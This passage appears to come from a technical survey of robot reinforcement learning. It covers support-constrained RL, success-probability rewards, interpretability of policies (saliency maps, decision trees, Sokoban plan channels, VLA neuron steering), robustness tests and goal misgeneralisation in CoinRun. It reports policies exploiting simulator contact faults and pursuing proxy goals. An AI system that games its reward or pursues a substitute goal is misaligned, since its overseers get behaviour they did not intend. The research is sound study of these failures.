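Practice in simulation has a further risk, because a policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* presents a method called SCORE that limits this. It starts with a flow-matching policy for each task, much smaller in scope than a vision-language-action model, which has learned from 90 to 170 demonstrations on a real arm with a multi-fingered hand. Like DSRL, SCORE leaves this base policy unchanged and learns which random input z to feed it. It does so in simulation, and also learns a small correction to the movement:

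movement = base policy(observation, z) + correction

The base policy's support is the set of movements it can produce in a situation. Choosing z makes some of these movements more common and others rarer, while the correction allows slight departures from them for precision.

A more familiar safeguard penalises a policy for changing how often it makes each movement. Suppose the base policy reaches a light bulb by a slow detour 95% of the time and directly 5% of the time. The penalty discourages the policy from taking the direct route every time, even though people demonstrated both routes. A limit on the support allows this change because it only rules out routes that the base policy never takes.

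The researchers compared these approaches on eight tasks, including pushing a ball into a small goal. They used the success test as the main reward. The table shows success rates.

| Training in simulation | Eight tasks, simulated | Eight tasks, real | Ball into goal, simulated | Ball into goal, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 1.8% | 37.8% | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| No constraint | 61.8% | 17.8% | 91.1% | 20.0% |
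| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Correction only | 68.3% | 59.5% | 39.4% | 40.0% |
| Choice of z only | 76.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% | 60.0% |
| SCORE (choice of z and correction) | 76.2% | 89.9% | 50.4% | 60.0% |

The simulated tests were often harder than the real ones because they varied the starting positions and the physics more. Without a constraint, the policy succeeded in 91% of simulated attempts by striking the table hard with the hand and trapping the ball. This relied on faults in how the simulator modeled contact, and it was dangerous and rarely worked on the real robot. The success detector was correct in every simulated episode, so a better one would not have helped.

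SCORE also finished its tasks in 36.8% fewer steps than the base policy. Each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, so the individual results are rough (the 60% for the ball task is 9 goals in 15 attempts), but SCORE beat the base policy on all eight tasks.

Here nearly all the movements come from the demonstrations, and the robot learns from the success signal when to use each one. Demonstrations that include mistakes and retries can therefore be more useful than clean ones. The researchers started with 70 recordings of picking up a cube and added either 40 more clean grasps or 40 recordings in which the operator missed or dropped the cube and tried again. The base policy did no better with the retries than with the extra clean grasps. But after SCORE, the robot succeeded 100% of the time with the retries and 40% without them, because it could now choose to recover from a miss.

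### Rewards from the predicted chance of success

The success signal can also train a model that scores every step. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to estimate, from the most recent camera images, the probability that the episode will succeed. At the end of an episode, the training target is the success label. At every earlier step, the target is the model's own estimate one step later, so information from the label spreads backwards, as in Q-learning.

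Suppose an arm closes its gripper on a bowl. In 60% of recorded cases, the next images show a firm grip, and the model estimates a 0.9 chance of success. In the other 40%, they show the bowl slipping, and the model estimates a 0.2 chance. The estimate for the moment of closing then settles at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Wu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and an ideal model, this procedure gives the true probabilities.

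The robot receives a reward of p − 1 at each step, where p is the estimate. As with Fang and colleagues' progress scores, subtracting 1 keeps the arm from earning reward by waiting. This reward is not potential-based, so the robot could still get a higher total reward by failing early in tasks where failure ends the episode.

The term "demonstration-free" applies only to the reward model. It learned from 1,600 simulated attempts by an existing policy, about 56% of which succeeded on LIBERO. Its training used slightly more information than success or failure labels, because failures that resembled successes received partial credit. The policies it helped train had all started from demonstrations.

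On real robots, Wu and colleagues alternated between updating the reward model with the robot's latest episodes and updating the policy. Success rates rose by 20 to 26 percentage points over the policy trained only by imitation, and by 35 to 36 points in unfamiliar conditions. When they trained the reward model only once, on the same data, the final success rates were 8 to 12 points lower. They did not test the bare success signal on the real robots, so these figures show the benefit of further training with this reward, but not how much of that benefit the success labels alone would have produced.

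### Where success labels did not help

A policy that never succeeds can't learn from a success signal. Li and colleagues trained the same model after 0, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations per task. Each cell shows the success rate before and after practice.

| Demonstrations | Average of five tasks | Can next to pot | Phone on stand | Picking up two bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
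| 100 | 7.3% → 25.4% | 9.4% → 51.6% | 10.1% → 18.8% | 1.2% → 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% → 50.4% | 28.1% → 61.2% | 17.1% → 39.6% | 29.7% → 68.3% |

The model had already learned from a large collection of robot recordings, but without demonstrations of these tasks it never succeeded. At a success rate of 1.2%, only about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. Li and colleagues conclude that practice needs a minimum of initial skill. This minimum seems to vary by task. In the table, the can and phone tasks started at almost the same rate after 100 demonstrations, yet practice added 42 points to one and 9 to the other.

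Starting with some skill is not enough if the robot gets little practice. Wu and colleagues trained with each reward for 6,400 simulated episodes on LIBERO-Long. The bare success signal lowered the success rate by 1.4 points, and a reward like that of π∗0.6 raised it by 2.2. With 500 test episodes per policy, both changes could be due to chance. Robometer, the general reward model that had encouraged simulated arms to open the wrong drawer, lowered the success rate by 13.8 points, while the success-probability reward raised it by 10.8. Li and colleagues gained 12 points on the same tasks with the bare signal, but they used a different model and more than twenty times as many episodes.

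Further training cannot add a movement that the base policy never produces. The SCORE researchers tried to teach their arm to pick up a carrot, which requires a precise pinch. A base policy for bottles sometimes pinches the neck of a bottle, and after training in simulation with a carrot, it succeeded 67% of the time in the real world. A base policy for cups, which grasps from the side, failed even after the same training. When the researchers put cubes around a bottle, further training brought the success rate to only 56%, and all the successes were on one side of the workspace. They suspect that the base policy could not distinguish the bottle from the cubes, in which case choosing among its movements would not help the robot find the right object.

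## Finding out what a learned strategy does

When the arm trained with SCORE failed among the cubes, the researchers could only suspect that its policy had confused the bottle with the cubes. With a hand-written program, they could have checked. If a robot that follows the student's soccer rules turns left, a programmer can open the log, find the condition that applied (the ball was out of view and had disappeared to the left) and edit it. A program can also log every number in a neural network's computation, but the network is still opaque because a left turn results from millions or billions of multiplications and additions, and no single one of them is the reason for it.

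The contrast is weaker for large programs. Every part of B-Human's duel skill and of the drone's behaviour tree was easy to read, but the parts interacted in ways nobody had intended. These interactions left the player with no permitted kick and the drone without its battery check.

The reward used in training is very easy to read. "1 for a goal, otherwise 0" is far easier to understand than B-Human's 150,000 lines of code. But a reward only describes what training favours, and few people would guess from this one that a humanoid will roll across the pitch and knock the ball in with a leg.

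### Staged tests and value maps

The simplest way to study a policy is to put the robot in a chosen situation, change one thing and compare what it does. Haarnoja and colleagues did this with a soccer humanoid that had learned from goals, helper rewards and matches against earlier copies of itself. In one simulated test, the opponent stood still with the ball. In all ten trials, the learner walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, where it could block a shot, before turning to approach the ball. When the opponent stood away from the ball, the learner went straight to the ball.

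Some RoboCup teams write this defensive move by hand. The humanoid learned it without any reward for standing in that place, though it lost reward for conceding goals and for heading into an opponent less than a metre away. The second penalty might explain part of the detour. The humanoid blocked first in all ten trials, but a robot that does so only 74% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of that result.

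On the real pitch, the researchers placed a motionless opponent halfway between the robot and the ball. The robot walked around it in all ten trials and scored in nine. When the opponent was off to the side, the robot took the direct path and scored in 13 of 14 trials.

In another test, the robot took about 30 short steps to approach an opponent who had the ball, and about 20 longer ones when the opponent was elsewhere. Human defenders also shorten their steps, which lets them react faster. Haarnoja and colleagues write that it is unclear why the robot did so. It may have moved more slowly just to stay between the ball and the goal.

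To understand such choices better, the researchers mapped the value function. They fed it invented situations, moved one player or changed the ball's velocity, and coloured each position by the predicted return. When the opponent was far from the ball, values were highest where the learner could shoot. When the opponent was close to the ball, ridges of high value ran along the lines where the learner would block a shot. This supports the explanation that the learner was blocking shots rather than merely avoiding the opponent. The maps also had a dip around the opponent, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for heading into it.

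The value function helps train the policy, but the robot does not use it during a match, so a value map is indirect evidence about the policy. The values also combine the reward for goals with all the helper rewards, and they may be wrong in situations that were rare in training.

The researchers also compressed the 20 joint angles into three dimensions and plotted the robot's movements as paths. The scripted walk repeated the same closed loop. The learned walk traced spirals because no two steps were quite alike, and running and slow walking appeared in separate regions. Kicking and getting up varied much less, possibly because training had tied getting up to scripted poses. Such a plot can show how many distinct movements a policy has, but not what triggers them.

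### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influence the policy's choice of action. One way to make it is to blur a small patch, measure how much the action probabilities change, and repeat for every patch. If the map highlights the ball rather than the spectators, the policy appears to be relying on the relevant part of the image.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested such interpretations in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), using networks that play Atari video games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall is valuable because it lets the ball get behind the bricks. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the network had learned to aim for it. The researchers then mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel to the other side. If the network recognised tunnels, the maps should have highlighted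 the tunnel in its new position, but they did not do so reliably. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but poor at confirming them.

Even an accurate map shows only a location, so a bright patch on an opponent could come from a policy that avoids the opponent or from one that runs into it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) chose not to use such methods in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* because the results can depend on subjective interpretation.

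### Copying a network into a decision tree

Another option is to replace the network with something readable. Policy distillation trains a second policy to imitate the first. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama used decision trees, which are nested questions such as "is the ball left of the paddle?" that end in an action. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

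1. Run the network and record which action it takes in each situation.
2. Train a decision tree on these examples.
3. Run the tree, which makes mistakes and gets into new situations, and record what the network would have done there.
4. Add these examples and train a new tree. Give more weight to situations in which a wrong action would lose a lot of future reward, according to the network's Q-values.
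5. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

A decision tree divides all possible situations into a limited number of regions with one action each, so a solver can check every region. The researchers proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. In their experiments, the trees performed as well as the original networks.

These proofs guarantee only the tree's behavior, not the network's. Suppose a tree agrees with a soccer network on 99% of decisions, and a ten-second episode has 300 of them. The two will then disagree about three times per episode, possibly on the kick. If the disagreements are independent, only 5% of episodes will have none. An engineer who wants the guarantee therefore has to run the tree on the robot and accept any skill lost in copying.

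Pong and the cart are also easy cases, because a few numbers describe the situation and there are only a few actions. A tree that closely matched the policy of a humanoid with 20 joint angles might have too many branches for a person to read, even if a solver could still check it.

### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban network

Researchers can also study the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. They have done this most thoroughly for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

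Guez and colleagues designed this type of network in 2019 with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. Researchers suspected that these networks had learned to plan because they solve hard levels and do better with extra time.

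In the study by Bush and colleagues, the reward combined a success signal with other rewards and penalties. The network received +10 for solving the level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.01 for every step. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network with the same rewards except for a larger penalty of 0.1 per step. Solving a level in 60 steps without pushing any box off a target would give a total reward of 13.4 under the first scheme and 8 under the second.

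Bush and colleagues used linear probes to answer questions such as "in which direction will the player next push a box off this square?" The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. For each square, a probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer holds there, computes a weighted sum for each answer, and picks the answer with the largest sum. Such a probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself.

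To check this, the researchers trained other probes directly on the picture of the board. They scored both kinds with F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with false alarms and misses. When probes could use a 3 × 3 patch of squares, the network probes scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on the four directions, and the board probes scored about 0.4. The network therefore contained information about its future moves that was not obvious from the board. When plotted as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

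A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and its weights for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long route. If the network used these activations as its plan, the changes should make it take the long route and still solve the level.

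| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random weights, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

In other levels, pushing the nearest box onto its target would block a corridor that the player still needs. The network solved none of 200 such levels when it had to move immediately, but it solved most of them after standing still for a few steps. Writing part of the right plan into its activations could replace this wait.

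Taufeeque and colleagues went further and worked out much of the procedure. Their network came from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study that used probes. They found that they didn't need probes, because single channels held the plan. In a channel for "box right", a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and assigned 59 to the paths of boxes and the player. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

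The network plans by marking a first step next to each box and each target, then extending these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative number, which spreads back along the path and erases it. Where two paths compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. To test the role of walls, the researchers forced the negative numbers to be positive, and the network then planned a route straight through a wall.

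Taufeeque and colleagues also found a difference between the reward and what the network had learned. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 in training, but the numbers in the path channels do not fall as a route gets longer. The network usually picks the shorter route because it connects the box and target sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes. Someone who looked only at the reward would have expected the network to calculate route lengths, and so would have mispredicted its choice when a longer route connects first.

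This account is unusually complete, and the main mechanisms reappeared in four other networks trained in the same way. However, 21 of the 96 channels have no label. Sokoban also makes the network easier to interpret, because its grids line up with the board and a plan looks like a path. A policy that turns camera images into joint angles may not have such a convenient layout.

### Reading and steering robot-arm models

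Vision-language-action models are much larger, but their early training on text helps researchers interpret them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied OpenVLA and π0-FAST. In certain layers, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the computation, multiplied by how active the neuron is. The researchers compared each list with the model's vocabulary to see which words it makes more likely. They called a neuron "slow" if several of those words were related to slowness.

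Such neurons remain after robot training, although the finished model outputs only movements. To test whether they affect those movements, Häon and colleagues picked 10 or 20 with a common theme and held their activity at a constant value. In simulation, the arm moved about 28% further per step on average when they fixed "fast" neurons than when they fixed "slow" ones.

They then trained π0-FAST on demonstrations by their own robot arm that varied in speed or lifting height. The instructions mentioned neither. Activating "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. "High" and "fast" neurons changed little, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast. Each condition had only ten runs. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified commands, and the researchers measured what the steered model would have commanded.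 They warn that labels can be misleading because a "slow" group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced whole sets of activations instead of single neurons. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then copied them into the same model while it worked in a different scene with a different instruction. With π0.5, the arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. With two other models, the figures were 52% and 57%.

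On a real arm, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 cm after the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm released at the position from the recording, after picking up the wrong block if one was there or closing on air if none was. They conclude that the activations encode places in the workspace, not objects. The test was somewhat biased towards this result, because they overwrote the activations late in the part of the model that produces movement, which left little computation in which the new camera image could correct the path.

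They also found that tools that summarise activations can lose information the model needs. One such tool reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activations, but when the researchers ran the model on its output, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The tool had averaged over the separate moments of a planned movement, which erased the difference between approaching an object and gripping it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies similar swaps to the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate movement, to find where changes in an instruction's wording take effect.

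### Why an arm reaches for the old place

In November 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues asked in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* what happens inside a model when it reaches for a place that an object has left. They tested six models on simulated tasks such as picking up a carton of orange juice. In each scene, they swapped the requested object with another, kept the instruction the same and recorded where the gripper first closed.

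π0 closed its gripper at the object's old location, the one from its training, in 197 of 200 episodes, and never on the object itself. Four other models did the same almost every time. Only π0.5 sometimes reached the object, in 42 of 200 episodes.

The arm may be repeating whatever it usually does in this scene, or it may be going to a place it learned to associate with the instruction, and watching it doesn't show which. To find out, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA still went to the place of the scene's original task, so the instruction hardly mattered. π0 and π0.5 mostly went to where the newly requested object had been during training.

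To test whether π0 and π0.5 had failed to find the moved object in the image, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the model draws on each other part. Attention from the object's name to the image patches showing the object was 6.4 times that to an average patch in π0.5, but only 0.8 times in π0. π0.5 had apparently located the object but still reached elsewhere.

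In these models, an instruction can affect the arm's movement directly or by changing how the model processes the image, which then guides the arm. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn by setting its attention weights to zero. The table shows where the gripper first closed, with counts out of 200 episodes.

| Model | Route blocked | On the moved object | At its old place | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
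| π0.5 | None | 29 | 119 | 52 |
| π0.5 | Through the image | 0 | 112 | 88 |
| π0.5 | Direct | 64 | 61 | 75 |
| π0 | None | 0 | 197 | 3 |
| π0 | Through the image | 0 | 126 | 74 |
| π0 | Direct | 0 | 198 | 2 |

The count is strict. It puts a grasp under "elsewhere" if the object had moved to a place the model knew from another task, because the model might have been grasping there from memory too.

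In π0.5, the route through the image pulls the arm towards the object, and the direct route pulls it back to the remembered place. Blocking the direct route raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81. In familiar scenes, the arm still made 199 successful reaches out of 200 with that route blocked, because both routes lead to the same spot there. In π0, blocking either route did not stop the arm from going to the remembered place. The two models fail in the same way for different reasons, which a staged test alone would not have shown.

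The diagnosis led to a repair without retraining. At each stage of generating a movement, the researchers calculate how much each route contributes, then use

new movement = original + 5 × (image route) − (direct route)

The repair raised π0.5's success rate on ten tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, while its success rate on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The repair depends on the model having found the object. It did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the name did not lead the model to pay special attention to the bottle.

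### What the success signal adds to the problem

π0 and π0.5 learned from demonstrations rather than success signals. In those demonstrations, each object was always in the same place for a given task, so looking for the object and remembering its place produced the same movement, and training did little to favor looking. Practice with a success signal would have had the same flaw if the objects had stayed in place, because both habits would have scored 1. If the objects had been moved, reaching for the old place would have scored 0. More varied demonstrations would also have helped. The shortcut therefore came from a lack of variety in the training data rather than from the training method.

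How hard a policy is to understand likewise depends mainly on its form. Asada and colleagues' robot learned from goals alone, but its policy was a table, so anyone can look up what it will do. The Sokoban networks also learned from reward, and researchers now understand them better than any of the arm models that learned by imitation. Because these systems differ and do different tasks, a cleaner test would train the same network once by reward and once by imitation, then compare how hard the two versions are to explain.

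Training on success alone makes behaviour harder to explain in one respect, because nobody has specified a method to compare it with. Li and colleagues could recognise the pushcut as new because every demonstration had shown the arm lifting the can. Helper rewards also suggest possible explanations. Haarnoja and colleagues, for example, traced the dip around the opponent to a particular penalty. A signal given only for goals suggests just one explanation, that the behaviour helped to score, and this can be false. The detours that Asada and colleagues' robot took probably did not help it score, and they may have had no purpose.

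## Testing whether a learned strategy holds up

Engineers can test a policy even if they cannot explain it. A high success rate in training does not show whether the robot can cope with changed conditions, whether it learned to aim for success or for something that merely coincided with it, or whether an opponent can find a weakness that ordinary opponents never exploit. A policy can do well on one of these and badly on the others. The same questions apply to hand-written rules, although researchers have rarely put rules and learned policies through the same tests.

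### How many attempts a claim needs

If a robot fails with probability f, its chance of completing n independent attempts without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.058 and 50 attempts, this is about 5%. So after 50 successes in 50 attempts, an engineer can rule out failure rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This limit is approximately 3/n.

| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
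|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Xu and colleagues' arm, which opened a box in 20 of 20 tests, could therefore still fail as often as one time in seven. A single failure in 50 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 6% to 9%.

Comparing two policies takes more attempts. If their true success rates are 80% and 90%, an engineer needs about 200 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

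These calculations treat the attempts as a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. Fifty shots from the same spot give little information about other spots, and extra attempts at familiar tasks give little about new ones. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, ran 500 simulated episodes for each condition, but each of their four task groups contained only ten tasks. When they repeatedly redrew the ten long tasks at random, allowing repeats, the top model stayed first in only 65% of the draws. Training also adds variation, since two runs with the same settings can produce policies of different quality.

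### Changed conditions

To test a policy under changed conditions, engineers keep some objects, positions or surroundings out of training. They then change one factor at a time and compare the success rate with the rate under familiar conditions.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested this with a simulated arm that had to put an object on a plate. They trained the vision-language-action model OpenVLA in two ways. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program, after which more demonstrations no longer helped. The other started from a model trained on 140 demonstrations and then practised with PPO. Its reward was 1 for placing the object and a small helper reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding it, which is close to a bare success signal. Both versions were trained with varied objects, table appearances and positions.

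| What changed in the test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table appearance | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong flickering texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New plate or other receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Object and plate outside the usual area | 56.8% | 80.7% |
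| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object jumps elsewhere during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% |

Reinforcement learning did better in every row, but its success rate also started almost 16 points higher. Relative to each policy's own starting rate, a new table reduced successes by 8% for imitation and 10% for reinforcement learning, so practice did not make the policy more resistant to that kind of visual change. When the arm started in a new pose, successes fell by 57% for imitation and 15% for reinforcement learning.

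The likely reason is that the planner's demonstrations contained no failed grasps and no moving objects. When the object suddenly changed position, the imitating policy kept moving the arm towards the old position, while the policy trained through practice redirected it towards the new one. During practice, the arm had also covered more of the workspace and held its gripper at more angles than in the demonstrations.

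Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison. Their imitating policy learned from only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped training early, yet it did better than the original imitator, so part of the original gap came from the weakness of that imitator. The table shows their success rates, grouped by type of change.

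| Training | Nothing changed | Visual changes | New objects, receptacles and wording | Changed positions and poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 million steps | 75% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2 million steps | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, 1 million steps | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning with a temporary penalty for departing from the imitator, 1 million steps | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |

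The advantage almost disappeared under visual changes but remained large when positions and poses changed. The order of training also mattered. A policy that first imitated all the demonstrations and then practised still did poorly when positions changed, possibly because it had fitted the demonstrations so closely that practice could barely alter it. The policy in the last row benefited from the demonstrations without this drawback, and it matched the long run of reinforcement learning in half the steps.

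Practice seems to help mainly in conditions similar to those practiced. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) trained a model in one simulator, using rewards for success alone, and then tested it in others. Success rates in the other simulators changed by less than one percentage point, including on a test with moving objects, where the rate rose from 25.7% to 26.6%.

Some researchers add training objectives to make policies more robust. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, found that reinforcement learning narrows a policy's behaviour overall but widens the range of ways it succeeds, which may leave it with alternatives when one way stops working. Rewarding this variety raised success under unfamiliar conditions by 5.3 points for π₀ and 2.0 for π0.5, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026), a version of OpenVLA trained with PPO averaged 77.9%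 success with new table textures, lighting, target positions and clutter. Extra training objectives raised this to 87.0%.

### Moved cameras and miscalibrated arms

Changes in lighting are among the easier changes for a learned strategy to handle. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) defines seven kinds of change to a standard set of simulated tasks, and later studies have reused them. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, 21.3 when objects moved or extra ones appeared, and 78.8 when the camera moved. Across the six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success averaged 58% with a changed camera and 60% with a changed robot, and the model that did best under familiar conditions did not do best under changed ones.

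Cui and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's equipment and set-up. They tested nine models on 11 kinds of change, each at five levels of severity. For the eight models that ran all the tasks, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. The table gives averages over all five levels for four of the models.

| Model | Nothing changed | Camera turned | Camera moved | Commands rotated | Commands too strong or weak | Different control rate |
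|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 75.1% | 93.2% | 84.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 70.1% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 91.0% | 66.1% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 66.3% | 91.1% | 65.3% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 32.9% | 29.5% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 55.7% |

"Commands rotated" means the arm's calibration is off, so it moves 2 to 25 degrees to one side of the intended direction. OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on images with visual changes. The extra training helped with camera changes but not with faults that leave the images unchanged. X-VLA showed the opposite pattern. It outputs the position the hand should reach, while the other three output how far the hand should move from its current position. With a target position, the controller can keep correcting the remaining error, which may be why miscalibration barely affected X-VLA. Testing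 only the camera or only the calibration would rank these models in the wrong order for some robots.

The control rate matters because OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight commands before it takes in a new image. At the usual 20 commands a second, the arm moves for 0.4 seconds without a new image. At 5 commands a second, it moves for 1.6 seconds without one, and each command also carries the hand further. In one replayed example, the same eight commands moved the hand 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. Making the model take in images more often recovered most of the loss at 5 commands a second.

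A policy can also pass a test because it doesn't rely on the information that was changed. Large errors in the reported hand position had no effect on NORA and MolmoAct because neither model receives that information. OpenVLA-OFT receives it but relies on the images instead. When the researchers added 2 cm errors to the controller's own position estimate, which made the arm move incorrectly, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one group of tasks fell from 96% to 47%.

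Comparisons with hand-written controllers are scarce. The nearest one comes from Cui and colleagues, who replayed recorded movements on the faulty arm to check that the tasks were still possible. They used a formula to cancel the known rotation or error in strength. The replays succeeded 93% to 107% as often as on a healthy arm. Each rate rests on 20 replays, so the values above 100% are due to chance. The formula used the exact size of the fault, which the learned policies were not given. The result therefore shows how well a simple rule can handle a measured fault, but not how a rule-based controller would cope with one that nobody has noticed.

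A new lens would cause errors in Asada and colleagues' servo controllers, because their formula contains the old lens's focal length, but a programmer could fix this by changing that one number. A neural network usually needs new training data instead, because it has no single number for the focal length.

### A goal that only coincided with success

A robot may also stay skilful in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a policy earning little reward in the new conditions while still acting as if it were competently pursuing some other goal. A robot that falls over on a new carpet doesn't fit this definition, because it has lost its skill. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, in which the reward stays high.

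Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The learned policy reached it reliably, even though the program kept generating new levels. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the player generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

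Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. The trained policy got the coin in 59.1% of them. A hand-written rule that ignores the coin and chooses at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.5%, by bumping into it. The trained policy's extra 3.6 percentage points may come entirely from avoiding enemies and not getting stuck, rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, the trained policy jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it.

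The success signal could not have prevented this. In every training level, going right and going to the coin led to the same place and earned the same reward. A larger reward, a perfect coin detector or more levels of the same kind would not have changed that. The two goals earn different rewards only in levels where they lead to different places. If such levels make up a share α of training, a policy that always gets the coin has a success rate of 1. One that goes right gets it in all the ordinary levels and, by the hand-written rule's result, in about 55.5% of the others, so its success rate is

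1 − α + 0.555α = 1 − 0.445α

With α = 0 the two policies score the same. With α = 0.02 the second policy scores 99.1%, a small difference for a training algorithm to detect. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the policy go for the coin far more often.

A soccer robot could easily learn a similar substitute. If the goal always stands against the same wall, pushing the ball towards that wall earns the same reward as pushing it into the goal. The robot arms that reached for an object's previous location had the same problem, although they had learned from demonstrations.

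### Finding out which goal a policy learned

A learned strategy can be tested by listing whatever always accompanied success in training, changing the setup so that each item no longer coincides with success, and seeing where the robot goes. The test also needs a baseline like the rule above, because a policy that ignores the target sometimes hits it by accident.

One test that separates the possible goals may not be enough. The CoinRun player might have been heading for the end wall rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the player went through it all 114 times it got there. The value function, which had guided the training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So the player's policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin.

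In another of their experiments, the player learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour had counted for more than shape. A third game rewarded the player only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the player still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. Collecting keys had been a good way to earn the reward when keys were scarce.

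More varied training is the simplest remedy, and the variation need not cover everything. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), players trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find it anywhere. How much variety is enough depends on the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested three maze games. In two of them, ordinary training on a random mixture of levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels required different behavior for the right and wrong goals, while in the third, 1% was enough.

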